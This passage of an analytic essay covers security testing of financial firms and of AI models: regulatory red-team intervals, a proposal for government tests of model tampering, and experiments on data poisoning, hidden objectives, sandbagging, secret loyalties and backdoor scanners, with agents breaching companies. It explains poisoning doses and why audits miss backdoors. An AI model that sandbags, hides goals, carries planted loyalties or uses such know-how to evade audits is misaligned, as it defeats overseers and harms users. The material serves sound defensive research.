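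A customer who sees a bank's certificate learns only that the bank held a proper test. The bank may have lost to the red team in every scenario. A bank that defends itself well can also be refused a certificate, for example because it broke the secrecy rules. The ECB can end a test that breaks the rules and order a repeat. Separating the certificate from the result seems sensible, since banks that had to win to be certified would be tempted to choose easy scenarios.

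The whole process takes about 60 weeks: six months to settle the scope, four weeks of intelligence gathering, 12 weeks of attack, ten weeks of reports and replay, and eight weeks to plan repairs. This doesn't include the time the authority takes to approve each document. Firms can finish some stages early, but the attack may run longer than the 12-week minimum.

### What tests of British firms keep finding

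DORA is too recent to have produced a public record of results comparable to that of CBEST, a similar programme that the Bank of England has run for longer. CBEST reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). British regulators publish these reports yearly and describe the tests' findings without naming firms.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. The weaknesses resemble those in the CISA cases. Testers exploited unpatched or inconsistently configured machines, weak passwords, and passwords employees had stored in spreadsheets or open file shares. They also exploited accounts with more rights than their owners needed, and monitoring too poorly tuned to detect the early stages of an attack. Some helpdesks did little or nothing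 to check the identity of the people they were helping.

Some firms had not separated their development systems from production. This separation is important for model weights because engineers who experiment with models need to change weights often. Without it, an attacker who steals one engineer's account may be able to change the model that serves customers. The Bank of England also recommends regular integrity checks to find attackers who hide malicious code inside trusted programs.

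The testers succeeded with 469 tactics across the 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. This is not a success rate, because the report doesn't include a count of failed attempts, and a single intrusion can involve many tactics. The report also doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness, so poor password storage may have turned up in three firms or in all 13.

The findings recur from year to year. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), the regulators wrote that the results "again" showed the importance of basic cyber hygiene, and two years later they still described some gaps as foundational. The reports are anonymous, so they don't show whether the same firms fail repeatedly or different firms make the same mistakes. The Bank of England blames quick repairs that don't fix the cause, such as weak control of accounts or an incomplete inventory of equipment. It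 wants firms to confirm that a repair has been installed, works in operation and reduces their exposure.

It also urges firms to change testing companies between assessments, and regulators will ask for an explanation when a firm has not. New testers bring different methods, which should help avoid the problem CISA saw at the federal agency, where defenders had learned to catch only their own red team.

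### How other rules set the interval

Other security rules set different intervals, but often for different kinds of test. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is best known for requiring a penetration test every year and after any significant change. The interval usually quoted for FedRAMP is also one year. Both sets of rules change, so an organisation should check the current text.

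| Rule | Kind of test | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 24 | Any appropriate test of systems behind critical functions | At least yearly |
| DORA, Article 25 | Vulnerability assessment at central securities depositories and central counterparties | Before every deployment |
| DORA, Article 26 | Covert attack on live systems | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| PCI DSS | Penetration test | Yearly and after significant changes, as commonly quoted |
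| FedRAMP | Penetration test | Yearly, as commonly quoted |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CA-8 | Penetration test | The organisation decides |

Frequency alone is a poor way to compare DORA's three-yearly tests with yearly penetration tests. A yearly penetration test may take two weeks and cover one system, while a simulated attack under DORA lasts for months and involves the whole organisation. DORA uses both kinds of test. *DORA*, a page on the testing rules from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes yearly tests of critical systems, further tests after major changes or incidents, and a simulated attack every three years.

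Little public evidence supports any of these intervals. The Commission cites past tests to justify its 12-week minimum, but neither Article 26, which sets the three-year interval, nor the technical standards give a reason for it. The EU's financial supervisors analysed costs and benefits when they drafted the standards, but the final text contains no figures. NIST avoids an arbitrary number by leaving the interval to each organisation, which then has to justify its own choice and may prefer one that costs less. Comparing similar banks tested at different intervals would help, but the CBEST reports don't allow this because they pool their results.

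### The case for and against three years

The best argument for a long cycle is that a firm needs time to make repairs. If a test takes about 60 weeks from notification to repair plan, a yearly cycle would start the next test before the firm had planned its repairs, and the new testers would find many of the same weaknesses. The Bank of England wants firms to address underlying causes such as an old login system or an undivided network, which can take far longer to fix than installing a patch.

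Cost and disruption are also reasons to test less often. The firm pays for two specialist teams and commits senior staff time for months, while its defenders investigate an attack without knowing it is an exercise. Every test on live systems also has some chance of causing the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. The Commission cites complexity and risk as reasons for limiting the tests to firms where they are justified, and the same reasoning supports running them less often. Experienced testers are in short supply, so more frequent testing could also lower the quality of the tests.

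However, much can change in three years: staff can leave, suppliers can change and someone can switch off an alarm. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next full test is 18 months away on average, and the fault will go untested for longer if that test leaves out the function concerned. The ECB makes this worse by refusing to count voluntary tests, so a bank that tests sooner must still follow the compulsory schedule.

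In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, Buch (2026), the head of the ECB's supervisory board, warns that AI models can find software vulnerabilities and produce working exploits at unprecedented speed. The ECB expects banks to submit action plans by 31 October 2026 (FMA, *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). That speed is a strong reason to patch faster but a weaker one for running the full red-team test every year, because if an exploit appears within days of a vulnerability becoming known, a yearly test is almost as late as one held every three years.

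A three-year interval therefore seems defensible for the full covert attack, provided that smaller tests take place in between and the authority shortens the cycle for firms at higher risk. But three years is much too long to wait to find out whether a particular integrity control works. The grid operator might replace its model several times in that period, and each new version could bring new adapters, storage folders and release scripts. A seeded test of the hash alarm needs neither threat intelligence nor a 12-week campaign, so the operator can repeat it after each change.

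## The 2026 proposal for government-led tests of AI integrity

In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne proposed that the US government organise test attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' infrastructure, and private specialists would try to alter their models. They cite Eligible Receiver 97 as the precedent. European banks, by contrast, pay outside companies to attack them, and a supervisor checks that each test follows the rules. The proposed US programme would cover developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it could include the company that trained the grid operator's model but not the operator itself.

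### Sabotage and subversion

An attacker who tampers with a model can make it perform worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, or make it serve the attacker, which they call subversion. A sabotaged control-room model might reason badly, or use so much computing power that its answers arrive late. A subverted one might give good advice except when a question mentions a particular substation.

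Sabotage is easier to detect because a weakened model scores worse on ordinary performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne also think sabotage is unlikely for now because AI is not yet essential to developing weapons, but they expect states to become more interested in it as that changes.

The crudest form of subversion is political bias, which evaluators can find by asking a model many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find, since the model would work for the attacker in any situation, without a trigger, and hide what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the ability to scheme in this way. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models with a narrower loyalty, which were trained to favour one politician only under particular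 conditions and do not plot on their own.

Most subversion would start with the training data. Anyone can plant text online that a developer might collect for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but they cannot control whether it passes the developer's filters. Post-training, which then shapes the model's behaviour, mostly uses private data. An attacker usually needs inside access to change that data, but can then read the filters and write examples that pass them. In both cases, the subversion happens before the developer signs the checkpoint, so the grid operator's hash comparison cannot detect it, which is a good reason to test the training process as well.

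### The likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne assess each kind of attacker by motive, skill and resources:

| Attacker | Assessment | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Most likely | Network intrusion, recruited employees, compromised suppliers |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Their own access to training systems and data |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed | Poisoned public data |
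| AI agents with goals their developers did not intend | Possible in the near future | Access they already have inside the company |
| Criminals seeking money | Not a leading candidate | Theft and ransomware pay better |

This ranking is based on judgement and is hard to check against past attacks. In a later post, Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to.

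The assessment of AI agents already looks dated. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue agents had breached companies a few weeks earlier. Such a breach could be the first step toward corrupting the next model's training.

Insiders could spy as well as tamper. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can justify unusual access and influence the reviews meant to restrain them. To test for this, testers would have to start with an executive's authority and see whether anyone refused an improper order, which a break-in by an intelligence agency would not show.

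### Two exercises and the gap between them

An attack on a model's integrity usually has two stages. The attacker breaks in, then uses that access to change the model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that ordinary red teams are good at the first stage but rarely know much about machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not be as skilled at breaking in as a state would be. Few people can do both, so the programme would test the stages separately.

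In the infrastructure exercises, intelligence teams would try to reach training data, computing clusters and the systems that developers use to build models. This list does not mention release systems or the servers that run models for customers, although "computing clusters" could include those servers. Miyazono's earlier proposal, *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, is also based on Eligible Receiver 97 but explicitly lists weights and deployment infrastructure as targets. Its list suits a deployed model better, because an attacker who can overwrite the approved checkpoint doesn't need to poison the model's training.

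In the model exercises, security firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with access that the company gives them. For example, the company might let them edit a post-training dataset, and they would try to use that access to plant a backdoor.

The two exercises would test both stages of an attack but not the hand-over between them, although Banerjee and Aarne say that together they would still test the complete attack surface. Suppose that an intelligence team breaks into a developer's network in four attempts out of ten, and that specialists with free access to the training data plant an undetected backdoor in five attempts out of ten. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 20% chance that a complete attack succeeds. But if only one of the four break-ins let the team change training data, the chance would fall to 5%. The 20% could also be too low,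 for example if the intruders found a signing key that nobody had thought to give the specialists.

An intruder may also have just three days before someone changes a stolen password, whereas the specialists may have had six weeks. Security staff might notice only a strange login, and the training team only a strange test result. Separate exercises cannot show whether the two groups would talk to each other, which their counterparts in the SILENTSHIELD case failed to do.

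The hand-over can be tested even though few people have both skills. The intelligence team could pass on exactly what it obtained, including the same account, permissions and remaining time, and the specialists could continue from there. If the break-in gave no way to change the model, the company would learn that too. It could then give the specialists extra access and record that it had done so, as European banks do when they give testers a "leg-up".

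There is some support for testing AI systems and their supporting infrastructure together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Specifications for top-tier red teams covering both came second for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The paper discloses that Gekker and two of the other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming.

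### Replica pipelines

Banerjee and Aarne want the model exercises to use separate computing clusters, copies of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints. Attacking a real training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. The restriction applies only to the model exercises, so the intelligence teams could presumably still attack a company's real network.

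Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know whether a replica would be realistic enough. It may lack the forgotten accounts that let attackers into the real system. Its staff may also know that any odd result is probably part of the exercise. A smaller model trained on less data may respond differently to the same poisoned examples, so a backdoor that fails on the replica might work on the real model.

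Pre-training is the hardest stage to reproduce in a test. Later training, including post-training, may remove the behaviour a poisoned example was meant to create, so a proper test could mean repeating most of the training process. But if testers poisoned the real pre-training data and the behaviour survived, the developer might have to restart the run, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be financially catastrophic. They are unsure how to test such attacks at all.

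For a deployed model, the company can recover some of the lost realism. The specialists could produce their backdoored checkpoint on the replica and leave it there. Testers could then send a harmless altered checkpoint of the same size through the real storage, signing and release systems. The company would learn whether its tests can find the backdoor and whether its integrity controls can stop an unauthorised checkpoint, without having to serve a dangerous model to real customers.

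### Starting with full access

The first model exercises would give testers full access to the systems, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would take these advantages away. Banerjee and Aarne want to find the minimum defences a company needs to detect and block attacks. The results might look like this (an invented example):

| Round | Testers' access | Backdoor detected? |
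|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit training data, read the filters, see the company's safety tests, 12 weeks | No |
| 2 | As in round 1, but without the filters | No |
| 3 | As in round 2, but without the safety tests | No |
| 4 | As in round 3, but only two weeks | Yes |

In this example, keeping the filters and safety tests secret didn't help, but limiting the attackers' time did, so the company should focus on finding intruders quickly. If testers had failed even in round 1, weaker attackers would probably fail too, and the company could have saved the cost of the later rounds.

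European bank tests work in the opposite order, giving testers more access when they get stuck. This is a better way to learn whether an outsider can get in, but starting with full access is better for studying the model because specialists do not spend most of the exercise trying to steal a password.

The rounds are only comparable if the testers do not carry knowledge from one to the next. Someone who read the filters in round 1 will remember them in round 2, so a company would need new testers or new filters. Defenders also learn, and they might have detected the backdoor in round 4 because they had already seen three similar ones. A careful programme would repeat each round several times, which would be expensive if every attempt required training another model.

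### A three-year plan without a test interval

The programme would begin with a pilot at one or two large AI companies that volunteer. Two or three more volunteers could join in year two. By year three, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne do not say how large the contracts would have to be.

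The proposal calls for "periodic" exercises but does not set an interval, even in its timetable for adding companies. A company in the pilot might be tested again the next year, or not for several years. The proposal also does not require a new test when a company releases a model or changes its storage system. It includes no repair deadlines or retests, although several of the earlier government cases went wrong after the testers had reported their findings.

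Miyazono proposes a much faster, $250 million pilot. A new government office would receive the money by day 30, sign contracts by day 60 and hold an exercise by day 150. Fourteen contracts of $10 million each would fund attacking and defending teams, and three of $15 million each would fund secure computing clusters, for a total of $185 million. But the exercise would take place on a date set in advance, so it would be a poor test of whether defenders notice an unexpected attack. The plan also sets no regular interval for tests.

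Government contracts seem the most plausible way to make participation compulsory. Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of War to set a policy against threats such as model tampering (Apollo Research, 2025). The policy must include standards for testing and auditing the integrity of the AI systems the department uses, and the department could presumably write those standards into its contracts. A general duty on AI developers looks less likely under the current administration. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, favours voluntary measures and disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

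### Government programmes by November 2026

No agency or company appears to have announced an integrity pilot of this kind by mid-November 2026, though a classified one might have begun without any public trace.

The closest public programme came from the same executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as an effort to protect federal infrastructure and work with companies on AI security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. Stanciuc reported that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework by early August. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the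 NSA has a key role in the framework, but that its deputy director did not name the participating companies.

These tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, not whether someone has altered the model or could alter it. A backdoored model could score the same as a clean one. Still, the programme gives the NSA a working relationship with some developers, which an integrity pilot would also need.

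Other federal measures deal more closely with integrity but do not include such an exercise. The defence act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, according to Legis1. Another section bars the government from eliminating certain cyber red teams without certification to Congress, which may protect some of the testers a pilot would need. The NSA, CISA and NIST have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as aimed at AI agents that act without instruction.

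Under a voluntary White House accord in September, AI companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Such an audit could look for tampering by outsiders, but it might miss a secret loyalty planted on the orders of a company's leaders, because the model would be working as those leaders intended.

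The government may still add integrity tests. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, must make recommendations within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department launched its own task force in November to prevent criminals and foreign states from manipulating American AI, though it seems to investigate rather than test. A letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November warns that AI models could compromise sensitive systems without users' knowledge, but the first priority it sets is using AI tools to find and fix weaknesses in existing software.

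### Secret results and shared lessons

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results so that attackers cannot use them as instructions, and to share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is unrepaired, especially if several developers use the same vulnerable software. There is less reason for it once the companies have repaired the weakness and testers have confirmed that the repair works.

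Anonymity would also be difficult in such a small programme. If two companies took part in the pilot, each would know that any finding not its own came from the other. Even with five companies, a detail about an unusual training system could identify its owner. The Bank of England's thematic reports protect anonymity better because they combine findings from a larger group of firms.

The grid operator would learn nothing under this arrangement because it is a customer, not a participating developer. Miyazono proposes releasing declassified summaries of the research on attacks and defences by day 180 and sending Congress an unclassified progress report each year. The integrity programme could similarly publish how many serious findings remain open, and for how long, without describing them. Outsiders know only from auditors' public records that some US military red-team recommendations were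 still open after six years.

### Government access and company independence

Banerjee and Aarne want government teams involved because AI companies have limited resources and less experience defending themselves against foreign states. But a company that lets an intelligence agency attack its training systems may show that agency how to change the company's models.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, uses Banerjee and Aarne's three types of subversion and argues that the executive branch has a conflict of interest when it evaluates models. The executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself. It also has power over AI companies through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. In 2025 the Pentagon signed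 agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company that depends on such decisions may adjust its models to please officials without being ordered to. The think tank therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body outside the president's control.

The commentary does not discuss the proposed exercises, but its concern applies to any government access to models. The concern is strongest when officials judge how a model should answer, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as neutral. Whether an intruder can overwrite a checkpoint is a much more factual question. Banerjee and Aarne's design also reduces the risk, since private firms would carry out the model attacks on replicas and no government team would need to change a real model.

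The intelligence teams could still find a route to the real weights and use it later. The company should hash its checkpoints before and after each exercise, log everything the testers do, and revoke their access when they finish. The evaluator proposed by the Foundation for American Innovation could inspect those records without recruiting its own hackers. These safeguards would not stop an agency from later using a weakness it had found and left out of its report.

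Executive Order 14409 raises a similar problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA both sets the standards for which models the programme covers and makes the final decision. The paper recommends outside assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An integrity programme that used them would still need someone outside the executive branch to check the results.

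## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted change in a model

Hash and signature checks cannot detect a change made during training, because the developer hashes and signs the weights after the change. Someone has to examine the model itself to find such a change.

Engineers can read the code of ordinary software, and security tools can flag suspicious edits to it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data leaves no such obvious mark, because the change becomes part of what the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes malicious code inside model files, which malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which is a learned behaviour with no code to find.

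When an audit of a real model finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers have therefore planted changes in models and measured how often auditors detect them.

### How little poisoned data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

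Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A bigger dataset therefore seems to offer little protection, and it gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

The planted behaviour was fairly harmless. The model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A control room would notice it at once and stop using the model. In other tests, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and poisoned fine-tuning data (used to train a finished model further) made one comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Complying with harmful requests is more serious, but an attacker would need access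 to the fine-tuning data, which is usually private.

Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from poisoned data faster, but that study tested poisoning after pre-training. No larger test of poisoned pre-training appears to have come out by November 2026.

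Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, so a developer's normal training might remove such changes by accident.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that was 0.1% poison, then put them through three stages of clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger either could occur naturally in a user's request or was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into something the agent would read. The table gives the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts after all the clean training.

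| Parameters | Trigger in the user's request | Inserted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts favours the attacker, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Larger models were more vulnerable, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, although they could not afford to test them.

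These attacks used far more than 250 documents. At 0.1%, the poison was roughly half a million short texts. When the researchers cut it to 2,500 texts, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that result is from a single run of one model. Neither experiment shows that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful behaviour that survives until deployment.

The poisoned models looked normal, which is the more worrying result for an auditor. After pre-training, their average score on general tests was within one point of the clean models' score. Without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer could therefore run its usual tests, find nothing wrong and sign the model.

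Something similar has probably happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Pliny worked alone, without access to DeepSeek's systems.

### Blind audits by people

In a blind audit, one team plants a change in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. An influential early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and they had trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (2026), a later paper by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four auditing teams found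 the objective.

One technique from the Marks audit was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another was to give it plain text to continue, with no conversation. Both can work because a model trained to withhold information when it answers questions may still output it in another role.

The teams did not have to rule out clean models built to mislead them, so the result doesn't show how often they would have wrongly accused a clean model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested for false accusations in its own audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models that a red team prepared for that audit. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their real ability on certain tests. The other three were clean, but the red team had given some models odd habits, such as switching languages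 or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The auditors, a team of three or four people, first spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal calculations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and labeled all three clean models as sandbagging. Labeling every model clean would have been correct for three of the five.

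The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its scores jumped. This restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved clean models too. It would also be hard to use against an unknown backdoor, because an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does has no correct answer to train the model on.

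Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also tried hard to cause false alarms, whereas a supplier's ordinary models would not be designed to cause them. But the auditors were specialists who knew what kind of fault to look for, an advantage that an auditor of a real model may not have.

Anthropic had more success with an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two clean ones. The problem was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. An attacker who poisoned a model would presumably want the change to stay hidden.

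### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one after they learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which they could run many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in particular situations, including a secret loyalty that showed up as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

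The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the model being tested to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model being tested. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

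Some tools made the agent perform worse. One was meant to make the suspect model more honest, but the model often reported faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time investigating them, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent sometimes misread it.

The scoring behind these figures is lenient, because a run counts as a success if any one of the agent's ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A company that received ten guesses about a real model would have to investigate each of them, and all ten might be wrong.

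The benchmark may also underestimate what auditing agents can do, because its agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent in an earlier test had found seven of ten planted behaviours. The two scores are not directly comparable, since the models and behaviours in the earlier test may have been easier.

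### Backdoor scanners

An auditor asks questions and watches for odd behaviour, whereas some scanners search for the trigger directly. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner around the observation that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its training data.
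2. It looks for phrases that keep recurring in those fragments.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of some ordinary questions and ranks the phrases by how sharply they change the model's internal calculations and answers.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked phrases on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The person running the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger. An approximate version is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger phrase.

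The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found the backdoor in 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to the trigger, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two older scanners and got lower detection rates than those scanners' inventors had claimed. In one group of 12 models, the new scanner found every backdoor, while one of the older scanners found a third of them. The new scanner could also do worse when other people test it on backdoors its makers didn't choose.

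*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some early evidence that Microsoft's scanner may miss backdoors that aren't triggered by a fixed phrase. The paper describes a backdoor that responds to conversations showing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the scanner can't rank a phrase that never appears. Microsoft acknowledges that its method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and recommends it as one defence among several.

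Auditors can also look for signs of a backdoor in how fine-tuning has changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every backdoor in its tests. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because they had learned in smaller steps than the clean models used to set the alarm threshold. A correction removed those false alarms, but for one family of models the threshold still depends on a single clean example. The grid operator could get similar false alarms if it set a threshold using one supplier's adapters and then tested a clean adapter bought from another.

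### Answers, weights and training data

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only its answers. These were not enough in the UK audit, because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. In *AuditBench*, however, the three best tools used only the model's answers. Tools that examined a model's internal calculations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on the others they often made no difference or lowered it. Still, the best tools needed unusual control over the conversation, such as writing the first words of the model's reply, which a hosted service may not allow.

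Someone who has a model's weights can do everything a customer can, and can also run a scanner, study the model's internal calculations or retrain a copy. The grid operator can do all of this because it runs the model on its own servers. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it wouldn't work for a customer who uses the model over the internet.

Only the developer normally has the training data, and 250 poisoned documents are very hard to find in it. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the training set for the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters can check every document, but Hu and colleagues argue that the filters would have to catch nearly all the poisoned ones, and that the most effective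 poison in their experiment looked like ordinary prose.

The training data is likely to be more useful once there is something to search for. If the operator's scanner found a suspicious phrase, the developer could look for it in the data and find out where it came from. A contract could require the developer to do this within a fixed number of days.

### What to include in a test

A test plan for a high-criticality system should cover the developer's model audit as well as the integrity controls. Testers could plant harmless behaviours in several copies of the model, mix them with clean copies and give them all to the auditors without saying which is which. Some of the clean copies should come from ordinary fine-tuning with different settings, since that was enough to cause errors in one of the detectors. The developer would then know how many planted changes its auditors find and how many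 clean models they wrongly flag. The grid operator can't run this test on the developer's staff, but it can ask for both numbers.

It is easy to read too much into a clean scan. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one) and that a scanner finds 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. If a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But if half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't find, and it finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. The chance therefore depends heavily on which kinds of backdoor attackers would actually use, which the published detection rates don't cover.

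Since an audit can miss a backdoor, the plan should also test what happens if the model is already compromised. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do, checking its commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control, and it assumes that nobody may ever be certain a model is clean. The grid operator could put a model that gives dangerous advice into its training simulator and see whether the engineers or the automatic limits stop the advice from being carried out.

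### Repeating an audit on an unchanged model

Repeating the same audit every year on the same weights is mostly a waste of effort. The Microsoft scanner missed backdoors because it failed to pick out the trigger phrase or ranked it too low, and it would probably miss them again for the same reasons. Auditors who have learned what was planted can't repeat the test, and a new team with the same methods may well miss the same things.

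The AI agents are a partial exception because their results vary from one run to the next. In one group of models, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent looked for a hidden bias against AI regulation through ordinary conversation and found it in one of 16 runs. At that rate, an operator that ran the agent once a year would take 16 years on average to find the bias. It would make more sense to do all 16 runs before the model goes into service, although someone would have to sort through the 160 guesses they produce.

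Changing the method helped much more than repeating it. With either of two better tools, the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. Auditing an unchanged model again is therefore worthwhile when a better tool becomes available or there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as news that someone broke into the developer's training systems. A new checkpoint or adapter needs its own audit because the old result doesn't apply to it.

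An old audit result stops being useful if the operator can't show that the weights are still the same. The hash check may therefore need testing every month even if the model audit does not.

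## Flaws and incidents in live AI services

A hash comparison checks files, but a model's answers also depend on the software that serves it, the instructions it gets before each question and the chip that holds it in memory. In 2025 researchers showed how to interfere with the software and the chip, and someone at an AI company changed a chatbot's instructions without permission. In 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores model files for developers.

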